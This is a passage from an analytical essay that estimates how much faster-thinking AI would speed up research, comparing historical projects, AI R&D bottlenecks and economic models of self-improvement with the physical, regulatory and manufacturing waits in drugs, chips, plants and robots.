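Yudkowsky and Soares add that a civilisation with spaceflight could have tested the theory in less than a day by comparing clocks. Relativity makes the clock on a GPS satellite gain about 38 microseconds a day, so a day is enough once a good clock is in orbit. But the theory dates from 1915, and nobody had an atomic clock or a rocket that could reach orbit until the 1950s. A fast thinker would have designed them sooner but would still have had to build them. The supplement's story of two clocks on the first GPS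 satellites also needs correcting. Engineers fitted the 1977 test satellite with a relativistic correction that could be switched on, ran the clock without it for about 20 days, and then turned it on.

### The Human Genome Project

The supplement's figures for the genome project match the official account. The project began in October 1990 and was planned to take fifteen years and cost three billion dollars. Its leaders announced completion in April 2003, more than two years early, at a cost of 2.7 billion in 1991 dollars. Yudkowsky and Soares see this as an example of intelligent people finding and removing bottlenecks.

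However, they place the burst of progress too late, in the final two years. The international team's 2001 paper on its draft shows coverage rising from about 10 per cent to more than 90 per cent over roughly fifteen months, and the draft was ready in June 2000. The team spent most of the last three years closing gaps and correcting errors.

New sequencing machines made the burst possible, along with more money and competition from the company Celera, which entered the race in 1998. Thinking also contributed directly near the end. In 2000 Jim Kent, a graduate student at the University of California, Santa Cruz, took about a month to write the program that put the public project's fragments in order. An agent at s = 100 could have done a month's thinking in less than eight hours, but this would have shortened the twelve-and-a-half-year project by only about a month.

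The sequence completed in 2003 also left out about 8 per cent of the genome, mostly long repeats. Short fragments of repeated DNA look alike, so even a perfect reasoner couldn't always tell from the data where each one belonged. Researchers filled the gaps in 2022, after they had machines that could read much longer stretches.

People finished the project's fifteen-year plan about 1.2 times faster than they expected, which modestly supports the idea that intelligence removes waits. The best argument for a larger gain is that a fast-thinking AI might have designed better machines much earlier. But we can't tell from the record how much of developing those machines was thinking and how much was building and testing prototypes.

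### Where thought can stand in for tests

Thinking replaces experiments most easily when the data already exist. Observations of Mercury's orbit, the Protein Data Bank and the MarsHill genome all contained information that people had not yet extracted. Before committing to a project, a laboratory can check whether its existing measurements are likely to contain the answer by asking whether two competing explanations predict different things about them. If they predict the same thing, as with the repeats in the genome, more thinking about those measurements can't decide between them.

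Simulation can also replace tests when enough past experiments exist to check it against. Researchers have thousands of past experiments on protein structure, so they can measure how far off predictions are. The effect of a new enzyme on a living cell is much harder to simulate, since far fewer experiments exist to correct the model.

When tests are cheap and quick, an agent can try an idea, learn from the failure and try again before its deadline. A Lean check takes hours, for example, and a cell-free reaction takes less than a day. Saving a one-day test rarely decides whether a project meets its deadline. Extra thought is most valuable where each test is slow and a modest number of good guesses can reduce the number of rounds, as with the laboratory that could test only six proteins at a time.

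The gain from existing data may not last. Yoon and colleagues write that sequence databases double about every four years. An agent that had read everything in them would have to wait four calendar years for the data to double, however fast it thought. By a three-year deadline, the data would have grown by about two-thirds. The agent might find more by rereading the old data with better ideas, but after the first thorough pass its supply of new data would depend on how fast other people collected it.

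## How much faster AI research goes when the thinking speeds up

An agent that has read every public genome has to wait for biologists to sequence more, but AI researchers can usually produce their own results because their experiments are computer programs. They write code, train a model and measure what it can do, and their longest waits are mostly for computing time. AI companies also use their own models for this work, so AI research is the best place to see how much faster a field progresses when more thinking is available.

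### What AI research waits for

Testing an idea for a better training method requires training a model with it and comparing the result with a model trained the old way. Each training step adjusts the model that the previous step produced, so the steps must run one after another. More chips shorten each step only up to a point, and training a leading model takes weeks or months no matter how quickly its designers think.

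Experiments use far more computing than the final runs that produce released models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10 per cent for final runs.

A laboratory can shorten these waits by using more chips, though it can't speed up a cell culture this way. An experiment that needs 1,000 chip-days lasts ten days on 100 chips and one day on 1,000. But a laboratory has a limited number of chips at any moment. Suppose a project needs 300 days of thought and 30 experiments of 1,000 chip-days each, and the laboratory has 300 chips. The experiments take 100 days, so people need 400 days and an agent at s = 100 needs 103. If the agent used its speed to design ten times as many experiments, they would occupy the same chips for 1,000 days. To finish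 sooner, it has to choose better experiments or make each one use fewer chip-days.

An AI's thinking also uses chips that could be running experiments. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at 1 per cent or less, but its present size is unknown outside the company.

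Testing and review also add delays. METR (2026) had ten working days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 to assess whether the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's AI research. Those two weeks are almost four subjective years at s = 100, although the company's own research can continue in the meantime. People also have to review AI-written code, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes this as a new bottleneck because staff now produce so much more code. An automated reviewer checks every proposed change, but in a retrospective test it would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website.

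### Ten copies and one fast mind

Most of the extra thinking in AI companies today comes from running more copies. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Current models finish whole tasks only several times faster than people.

Economists often describe the value of extra researchers with an equation from Charles Jones, which Cunningham and colleagues apply to AI:

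Ȧ = L^λ × A^(1−β).

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, which rises as a given level of ability takes less computing to reach. On one simple measure, the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 by 2026. Ȧ is the rate at which A improves, L is the amount of research labour, and β measures how quickly further progress gets harder. The exponent λ, which is unrelated to the growth rate in Burtsev's equation, determines how much additional researchers speed up progress.

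If λ is 1, ten times as many researchers make progress ten times as fast. If λ is 0.5, which is Hanson's square root, they make progress 3.2 times as fast, and if λ is 0.3, only twice as fast. λ can be below 1 partly because some steps have to wait for others and two groups may try the same idea without knowing it. Copies of one model might duplicate each other's work more than people do, because they start with the same knowledge and are likely to suggest similar things. But they can share their notes more easily.

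A single fast mind avoids these losses. If λ is 0.5 and only thinking limits progress, ten copies make research 3.2 times as fast, while one mind running ten times as fast could make it up to ten times as fast. The equation uses one term, L, for both cases, so anyone forecasting the effect of AI with it has to decide whether the extra labour comes from more copies or faster thinking.

Nobody has a good estimate of λ for AI laboratories. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) treat it as a penalty for working in parallel and list it among the quantities they still plan to estimate. Cunningham and colleagues combine it with β in a single measure of the return to research, so their figures don't give a separate value for λ.

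One Anthropic experiment gives an idea of what copies can do. The company gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings. Anthropic measured how far they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two people closed about 23 per cent of it in a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. A single agent working nonstop would have needed 33 days to put in those hours.

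The agents used about ten times as many working hours as the two people, so the comparison shows that a lot of AI effort can beat a little human effort on a well-defined problem. It does not show how much the agents lost by working in parallel. People also chose the problem and the scoring method, and the agents' solution did not transfer cleanly to the large models that Anthropic releases.

### Whether thought can replace chips

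That last failure matters because a laboratory may need experiments at full scale however much thinking it can do. Economists express how easily one input stands in for another as the elasticity of substitution, σ (the Ramsey rule uses the same letter for something else). In the version that Whitfill and Wu use, research effort F depends on computing for experiments, K, and on thought, L:

F = (aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

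The weight a, between 0 and 1, measures the importance of computing. If σ is above 1, thought and computing are substitutes, and enough thought can make up for a shortage of chips. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and extra thought raises research effort only up to a limit. The table shows the factor by which research effort grows when a laboratory gets more thought but no more chips, with a set to one-half.

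| σ | 10 times the thought | 100 times the thought | Unlimited thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | without limit |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | without limit |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At σ = 0.5, the formula turns into Amdahl's law, with a as the share of the job that does not speed up.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. If computing can easily replace people, a company should buy much more computing per employee when wages rise relative to the price of computing. In their data, each 1 per cent rise in relative wages went with about 2.6 per cent more research computing per employee. This gives σ = 2.58, which suggests that thinking and computing are strong substitutes.

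They then assumed that researchers need experiments close to the size of the company's leading models, so they measured computing power by how many such experiments it could support. This gave σ = −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra thought adds nothing unless the laboratory can also run more large experiments.

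The estimates differ because computing became cheaper while the amount that leading models needed grew even faster. If a chip-hour becomes ten times cheaper while models need a hundred times more computing, a full-scale experiment costs ten times more. The companies spent a growing share of their budgets on computing throughout. If computing is measured in chip-hours, that share grew as the price fell, which suggests that computing is a good substitute for other inputs. But the price of a full-scale experiment rose over the same period, so measuring computing in experiments suggests that it is hard to replace.

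Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always one-third of training computing, based on a single press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for the same company and year that implies experiments used nine times as much computing as final runs. The two figures may define research and training differently. A constant error in the ratio would not change σ, but a ratio that shifted over the years would. The assumption especially weakens the second estimate, because once the calculation controls for training computing, only changes in the number of employees are left to show how companies responded to prices.

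The first estimate also depends on how they calculate the price of computing. In one check it falls to 0.89, which they describe as similar, although this moves it from above 1 to below 1. The practical difference is small, since at σ = 0.89 with equal weights the ceiling on research effort is hundreds of times the starting level. The second estimate stays near or below zero in every check.

Other evidence suggests that large experiments are hard to replace. Cunningham and colleagues cite research finding that training algorithms improved about 2.5-fold a year for models at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold a year for small ones. Testing ideas only on small models would apparently have missed part of the progress. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found methods that suit large models because companies were building ever larger ones. A laboratory with a fixed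 stock of chips might look for different methods and find them.

A better thinker might also learn more from small experiments. If a researcher can predict the behaviour of a large model from a test at one-thousandth of its size, the same chips can run a thousand times as many useful experiments. Whitfill and Wu show that this ability doesn't change σ as long as it stays constant. If AI systems got steadily better at such predictions, they would be replacing waiting with thought, as the exchange rule describes.

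Cunningham and colleagues propose giving research teams random amounts of labour and computing, which would be expensive, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. If managers expected little from either increase alone but a lot from both together, labour and computing would be complements.

### Whether better AI pays for its own improvement

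A company that uses AI to build better AI gets part of its payback in the form of faster research. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this return is large enough to produce what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the computing used for training stop growing. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

(return to research) × (extra research effort per unit of capability) × (extra capability per unit of algorithmic efficiency) > 1.

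They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests of AI models. The return to research is how fast algorithms improve divided by how fast research effort grows. They set this ratio at 1 because both have roughly tripled every year. They estimate from the relationship between training computing and index scores that a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms adds about 0.065 points to the index score.

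A 15 per cent improvement therefore adds about one point. If each new point makes research at least 15 per cent more productive, the extra research eventually adds at least one more point, and the process sustains itself. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so for the process to sustain itself, switching to Opus 4.8 would have had to make Anthropic's research at least 15 per cent more productive.

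Their rough estimate of the actual gain is 9 per cent per point of capability. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in output. Spread evenly over 16 points, that is 9 per cent per point. At 15 per cent per point, output would have risen more than ninefold. At 9 per cent, one extra point of capability would lead to about 0.6 of another, then about a third of a point, and so on, for a total of roughly 2.4 points.

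Cunningham and colleagues stress how uncertain this result is, and small changes to the assumptions can reverse it. Each row below changes one assumption and leaves the rest as published.

| Assumption | Gain per point | Gain needed |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 9% | 15% |
| Staff output rose only twofold | 4% | 15% |
| Researchers' pay is a third of research spending | 3% | 15% |
| The whole fourfold gain came from the last 8 points | 19% | 15% |
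| Algorithms improve tenfold a year | 9% | 7% |

The second row is plausible because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. The third row accounts for the fact that better engineers do not provide more chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about a third of the cost of training a model is researchers' salaries, and in their model, quadrupling an input with that share increases total research effort only 1.6 times. The survey was also about Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16-point gap is between two other models.

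The last two rows point the other way. Cunningham and colleagues say the gain per point has been rising, so the latest points may be worth much more than average. They also cite an estimate that algorithms now improve tenfold a year, counting all stages of training. But research effort has probably also been growing faster than threefold a year, which would raise the gain needed.

Their paper also describes a way to estimate the gain without surveys. This method multiplies the value of better AI thinking by the share of its research budget that a company spends on running AI researchers. Older data suggest that one extra point of capability is worth 15 to 30 per cent more AI researchers. With the higher figure, the company would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI researchers to reach the threshold, and with the lower figure, even the whole budget would not quite be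 enough. No AI company publishes the share it spends this way.

A loop above the threshold might also stop early. Suppose training needs two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces that process's computing to almost nothing, training still needs about half as much computing as before, and further progress has to come from the other process. Some components also have little room to improve. Chip code that already runs at 50 per cent of its maximum efficiency can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI research to advance in growth spurts. They also think a spurt may improve narrow skills, such as optimising code, before the broader abilities that customers pay for. A company in that position would have much better research tools but might wait longer to recover its costs.

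### Fast steps in slower projects

AI has sped up individual steps of research far more than research as a whole. Anthropic gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

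These multiples measure the speed of the finished code, not how fast Claude thinks. Anthropic warns against reading them as real-world training speed-ups, since the result depends on how inefficient the starting code was. Companies have usually already optimised the code for their large models. Whitfill and Wu mention that AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent, found improvements in 2025 that cut the training time of language models by 1 per cent.

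Measures of everyday work show smaller gains. Anthropic's engineers merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, a figure the company says almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In its March 2026 survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated a fourfold gain in output from Mythos Preview over having no AI.

Anthropic also rates how much of its AI research and development its models carry out, on a scale from no AI involvement to fully autonomous work. At the second-highest level, "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint says Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February, and did none of it fully autonomously. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes the lack of a standard method and the risk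 of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. Even if the 26 per cent figure is accurate, it doesn't measure how much sooner the work is finished.

The overall speed-up is much smaller. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) summarises an August risk report in which the company said AI had made its internal research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, describes the model as "far from substituting" for the company's researchers and engineers. Anthropic's internal measures do not show a sustained doubling in the pace of development because of AI, and the company says outside testing was consistent with this conclusion.

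Amdahl's law could produce this pattern. The table shows how many times faster the whole process becomes when AI speeds up only part of it.

| Share of time that AI speeds up | That share goes 4 times faster | 52 times faster | Takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 1.96 | 2 |
| 75% | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 90% | 3.1 | 8.5 | 10 |

If the fourfold gain that staff reported is real, an overall speed-up of less than twofold means that the work that got faster originally took less than two-thirds of development time. If it took half, a project that originally lasted a year would take seven and a half months with a fourfold gain and just over six months with a 52-fold gain.

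Software development in general has a similar gap. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but releases by only 30 per cent. If coding took about 36 per cent of the time needed for a release, making it 2.8 times faster would produce 30 per cent more releases. Testing, review and decisions about what to build could easily take up the rest of the time. But 180 per cent is the top of a range, and more activity may not mean faster work, so this calculation shows only that Amdahl's law could explain the gap.

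Some of the extra work may be worth less. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors in Anthropic's systems by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this, and Anthropic gives it as an example of work that nobody would otherwise have done. Such fixes are useful, but four years' worth of them doesn't bring the next model four years closer.

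The fourfold estimate may also be wrong. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses an earlier Anthropic risk report, cites METR's research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from surveys like this one. In a separate METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that the available evidence is not enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI research, and that almost all of that evidence depends on what companies choose to disclose.

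Choosing what to work on may matter more than doing it quickly. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction and had a separate Claude model judge whether the researcher or the AI had proposed the better next step. The judge rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better 64 per cent of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, it rated the AI models' suggestions better only about 20 per cent of the time. If good choices determine most of the progress, a laboratory can run far more experiments without learning much faster.

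Finally, the gains may not have had time to show up. Better research tools lead to a better model only after a full development cycle, and Burtsev's limit comes from this delay.

These explanations predict different things. If slow steps are holding research back, unfinished work should pile up in front of them, and adding reviewers or chips should speed up development noticeably. Anthropic reports a backlog in code review and far more new ideas than it can pursue. If much of the extra work has little value, clearing the backlog would make little difference. If the gains are only delayed, the overall speed-up should rise over the next few models even if the tools stop improving.

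## How long trials, factories and roll-out take

An AI company can use a better model in its own research as soon as it has trained and tested the model. But most inventions earn nothing until someone has proved them safe, made them in quantity and delivered them to buyers. These stages often last longer than the research did, and thinking takes up little of that time.

The waiting time P in D = W/s + P combines waits with different causes. A vaccine needs about two weeks to build up protection because the immune system works at that pace. An application spends months with a regulator because the law requires a review and only so many people can carry it out. A company often finishes one trial before it pays for the next, since the first may show that the drug is useless. Biology sets the first of these waits, while law and thrift set the others. Writing F for the waits that physics or biology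 fixes, and R for those that come from custom, law or thrift, gives

D = W/s + F + R.

Money, planning or a change in the rules can shorten the removable waits, R. Thinking faster does not by itself shorten R or the fixed waits, F, although an agent may use its extra thought to find a way around some of them. Suppose an invention takes three years of thought, one year of fixed waits and four years of removable waits.

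| | People (s = 1) | AI at s = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Removable waits still in place | 8 years | 5.03 years |
| Removable waits gone | 4 years | 1.03 years |

Clearing the removable waits makes the agent 3.9 times faster than people, up from only 1.6 times. The mix of waits varies by industry.

| | Thinking | Physical process | Construction | Permission and queues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New medicine | Choosing a molecule, designing and analysing trials | Dosing patients and waiting for effects | A factory for the drug | Recruitment, ethics committees, drug regulators |
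| New chip | Design and fault-finding | Building up layers on a wafer | None if a plant exists, years if not | A place in the factory's schedule, scarce parts |
| Computing site | Layout and power engineering | Little | Months to years | Grid connection, permits, back-ordered equipment |

### Testing a medicine

A drug that looks promising in animals normally goes through three phases of human trials. Phase I tests safety and dose in 20 to 100 people, phase II looks for a benefit in up to several hundred patients, and phase III compares the drug with the alternative in 300 to 3,000. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* gives averages for 2011 to 2020 of 2.3 years for phase I, 3.6 for phase II, 3.3 for phase III and 1.3 for the regulator's decision, a total of 10.5 years. Applied Clinical Trials' *Applying pre-pandemic benchmarks to assess future speed strategies* reports a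 total of about eight and a half years for drugs approved between 2014 and 2018, including just under one year for review by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The work before human trials takes about 31 months, according to ASPE, the policy research office of the US health department.

None of these averages separates the time needed for biology from the time spent on administration, but other figures suggest that much of the total could be removed. According to the FDA's guide, summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, a phase I study takes several months, while the average for the whole phase is 2.3 years. A phase may contain more than one study, and between studies companies raise money, write the next protocol and sign up hospitals. The clinical stage also grew by 6.7 months between the drugs approved in 2008–2013 and those approved in 2014–2018, which Applied Clinical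 Trials links to more complex trial designs. Slower human biology can't explain that increase, though companies may have moved on to diseases that are harder to treat.

Some trials end only when enough patients have had a particular event, such as a heart attack. If the trial needs E events, and each of N patients has a yearly chance r of having one, it takes about

t = E / (N × r)

years. A trial that needs 300 heart attacks among patients with a 2 per cent yearly risk takes three years with 5,000 patients and six months with 30,000. Money can therefore shorten a wait that looks biological. But if the drug needs two years to affect the arteries, a six-month trial will find nothing however many patients join.

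How long a company must wait for biological results also depends on the law. Under the FDA's accelerated approval, a company may sell a drug based on an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, while it confirms that patients live longer. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* reports that drugs on this route finish clinical development about three years sooner. Among rare-disease drugs approved from mid-2020 to mid-2023, the median time in trials was 7.2 years, and 8.2 years for those without the FDA's fast-track or breakthrough status, according to *Clinical development and marketing application review times for novel orphan-designated drugs*. One cancer drug, adagrasib, took 2.9 years. The FDA gives these routes to drugs that look unusually promising, so the rules may not account for all the time saved.

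Investors wait even longer. *Research and development investments for biologics independently developed by US biotechnology startups* followed nine companies that took a drug to approval on their own, and the median time from first financing to approval was 13.5 years. Payback could begin only after approval. The median excludes companies whose drugs failed.

### The Covid-19 vaccines of 2020

Moderna's vaccine went from a published virus genome to emergency authorisation in 342 days.

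| Stage | Dates in 2020 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Genome published to final design | 11 to 13 January | 2 |
| Final design to first injection | 13 January to 16 March | 63 |
| First injection to start of phase III | 16 March to 27 July | 133 |
| Start of phase III to first result | 27 July to 16 November | 112 |
| First result to emergency authorisation | 16 November to 18 December | 32 |

An agent at s = 100 could have done the two days of design in half an hour, and the vaccine would have arrived about two days earlier. The design was quick because most of W was finished before the project began. Researchers had already spent years on related coronaviruses and had worked out how to hold the virus's spike protein in the right shape.

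Moderna saved time mainly by overlapping steps that companies usually take in order. It began phase II in May while it was still following the phase I volunteers, and phase III in July before phase II had ended. In August the US government agreed to pay about 1.5 billion dollars for 100 million doses, and the company manufactured doses before anyone knew whether they worked. If the vaccine had failed, Moderna would have had to throw them away. Companies normally wait to avoid that risk, but here the government took on most of it.

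Other waits remained. Volunteers had their second dose 28 days after the first, and Moderna counted infections only from 14 days after that, so no case could count in the first six of the sixteen weeks before the first result. The FDA also wanted a median of two months' safety follow-up after the final dose, because most serious reactions to vaccines appear within about six weeks. Moderna also had to wait for people to fall ill. The first result was based on 95 cases, 90 of them in the placebo group, among 30,000 volunteers. If the disease had been ten times rarer, the same trial would have needed roughly ten times as long to collect that many cases.

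The vaccine received full approval in January 2022, 22 and a half months after the first injection. That is less than a fifth of the usual 10.5 years from phase I to approval. Emergency authorisation took only nine months, but it requires less evidence. The pandemic helped by providing plenty of cases, willing volunteers and a government buyer. A trial of a drug that slows dementia could not produce results as quickly, because each patient takes years to get worse.

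People still had to wait for vaccines after they were authorised. The US government had aimed to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of 2020, but only about three million had received a dose by then. Every American adult became eligible in April 2021, four months after the authorisation.

### AI-designed drugs

So far, AI has mostly shortened the work that comes before trials. In *AI in drug discovery*, Raminderpal Singh (2026) describes the first drug with both its target and its molecule designed by AI to complete a phase IIa trial, an early test of benefit. Its developers went from target to preclinical candidate in 18 months, compared with three to four years by traditional methods. The trial had only 71 patients, all with a disease that scars the lungs, and their breathing improved more at higher doses.

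Suppose ordinary discovery takes 3.5 years and the human trials and review take 10.5, for a total of 14 years. Cutting discovery to 18 months would shorten the total to 12 years, making the whole process 1.17 times faster. Cutting it to zero would shorten the total to 10.5 years, making the process 1.33 times faster. These figures leave out the animal tests between the two stages, which would lower both ratios.

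As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug discovered or designed with AI, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The closest candidate is zasocitinib, which the agency is due to decide on in early 2027. Whether it counts as "AI-discovered" is disputed, because its discoverer, Nimbus, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation, and companies have no agreed test for the label. Two earlier candidates failed, one in phase I and one in phase IIa.

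Choosing better drugs could save more time than discovering them faster. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* reports that biotechnology companies built around AI get 45 per cent of their drugs through phase II, against 29 per cent across the industry, though it notes that the data are limited. A company that tested one drug after another, at 3.6 years each, would need an average of about 12.4 years to get one through at the industry's rate and eight years at the higher rate. A large company that tests many drugs at once would save money but not much time. The AI companies may also have picked better-understood diseases, which would raise their success rate even if AI didn't help.

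Simulated trials could help companies choose which drugs to test. They can take a month or less, according to KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials*, while real ones take years. In July 2026 a Copenhagen start-up, BioinvestGPT, gave Reuters its predictions for several large trials before the results were known, and five of the first six proved correct. Someone tossing a coin would get at least five of six right about 11 per cent of the time, so this is weak evidence. The wrong prediction was that a Novartis heart drug would succeed. A reliable simulator would let a company skip trials that are going to fail, but a successful drug would still need a real trial.

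### From design to chip

Engineers usually spend one to three years designing an advanced chip. A factory then builds up the circuits layer by layer on a disc of silicon, which takes about twelve weeks for ordinary chips and up to twenty for the most advanced. Packaging and testing add several more weeks. The engineers test the first samples, and if they find a serious fault, they correct the design and wait for the factory to make new ones.

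If the design takes two years and each run takes five months, a chip that needs two runs takes people 34 months and an agent at s = 100 about ten. If the agent gets the design right the first time, it needs only about five. This treats all design work as thinking, but engineers spend much of the design time simulating the chip on computers, and a faster thinker would still have to wait for those simulations.

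Not all of a wafer's weeks in the factory are chemistry. Wafers queue for machines, and in the simplest mathematical model of a queue, a wafer that needs t hours on a machine spends on average

t / (1 − u)

hours there, where u is the share of the time that the machine is busy. At 50 per cent, it spends twice as long as the processing requires, and at 90 per cent ten times as long. The most advanced machines cost hundreds of millions of dollars each, so owners keep them busy and accept the queues. A factory can send an urgent wafer to the front and save weeks, but it can do this for only a few customers at a time. An owner who wanted every wafer to move quickly would have to buy machines and leave them idle.

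Chip production also depends on the supply of parts. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, which stacks memory chips to move data faster. The chief executive of SK Hynix, the largest maker of this memory, expects the current memory shortage to last until the end of 2030, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix to start US AI chip output in 2029* (2026). The shortage could therefore delay a new processor even after its design is finished.

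### Plants and computing sites

SK Hynix is building a plant in West Lafayette, Indiana, that will cost about four billion dollars. The company announced it in April 2024, with production planned for the second half of 2028.

| Milestone | Date | Months since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | April 2024 | |
| US government finalises grants and loans | December 2024 | 8 |
| Ground-breaking | August 2026 | 20 |
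| Clean room ready (planned) | October 2028 | 26 |
| Mass production (planned) | Third quarter of 2029 | 9 to 11 |

The 28 months before ground-breaking are slightly longer than the 26 months of building that follow. They included a contested city decision to rezone the land and the company's own choices about when to commit its money. The plant is simpler than a full chip factory because it will package and test wafers that SK Hynix makes in Korea, as Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix to start HBM4E production in Indiana in 2029* explains. Even so, the first product is due about three years after ground-breaking, or 300 subjective years for an agent at s = 100.

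Developers can build computing sites much faster when they don't have to wait for a new building or grid connection. In 2024 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, says it installed 100,000 AI processors in Memphis in 122 days. It moved into an empty factory, and it brought in gas turbines because the local grid could not yet supply enough power. Developers who need a new building and a new grid connection usually take years. American power plants that opened in 2023 had typically asked to join the grid about five years earlier, and buyers of large transformers have recently waited two to four years for delivery.

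At the Memphis site, xAI ran turbines before it had air-pollution permits for them, and residents and civil rights groups objected to the fumes. The county later granted a permit for 15 turbines. A government can speed up or waive a permit, but people living nearby may then bear the risk that the wait was meant to reduce.

### Robots

Robots that could do most manual work might build the plants faster, but manufacturers would have to make the robots first. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report from the research institute Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. They think a new robot factory would take six to nine months in China if money were not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. Tesla's Shanghai car plant went from ground-breaking to trial production in eight months. Refitting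 a Western car plant takes six to ten months, so a company can avoid much of the extra time if a suitable plant already exists.

Most parts for humanoid robots are plentiful, except the precision reducer, a gearbox that turns a motor's fast, weak spin into the slow, strong movement of a joint. Factories make about three million of one common type a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids at six per robot if no other industry buys any. That is about thirty times as many humanoids as are made now. Reducer production is easier to expand than chip production because reducers need no clean rooms and their tolerances are measured in micrometres instead of nanometres.

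Denain and Rivière also looked at how quickly production has grown under pressure. American fighter plane production grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War mobilisation and 2.8-fold a year after it. The United States took four years to build up synthetic rubber production from almost nothing, even with wartime money. Comparisons of this kind suggest that if demand for robots surged at the end of 2027, production would reach 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. Their count of factories and parts gives lower figures, with 1.5 to 3 million a year clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible. They assume that ordinary people run the expansion, and they leave out robots that help to build robots, so their figures describe the start of a build-out.

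Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, calculates in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a worker paid $30 an hour would recover its price in six weeks. His calculation leaves out electricity and repairs. For the company that designed the robot, the payback period also includes the months or years before the factory opened.

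### How quickly an automated industry could double

If machines could do all the work of making machines, output could feed back into more factories without waiting for more workers. *The industrial explosion*, published by the research organisation Forethought in 2025, estimates the pace from how long a dollar of physical capital takes to add a dollar of value. If a dollar of capital adds v dollars of value a year, and owners put a share i of that into more capital, then, ignoring wear, the stock doubles every

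ln 2 / (v × i)

years. With v = 1, which is a round number for illustration, it doubles in about eight months if owners reinvest everything and in three and a half years if they reinvest a fifth. One of the authors acknowledged in the comments that people reinvest only about 20 per cent of output today, and that the estimate implicitly assumes 100 per cent. The speed factor does not appear in the formula. Faster thought helps only if it leads to equipment that adds more value per dollar.

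Binder reached a similar pace with different data. He used US government tables for 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, then calculated how fast the economy could grow if robots and computers replaced the workers. Output doubles roughly every year, or in well under two years with construction delays included. With half of output reinvested, it doubles every 20 months. He is cautious in assuming no new technology, but he also assumes that AI can already do all the work.

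This is the pace of an economy that is already automated. Binder expects total output to take several years to double starting from today's factories, and electricity generation about four years. The existing economy has few robots and too few of the machine tools that make them. An invention that needs new capacity would be delayed by these slow early years, whatever the eventual growth rate.

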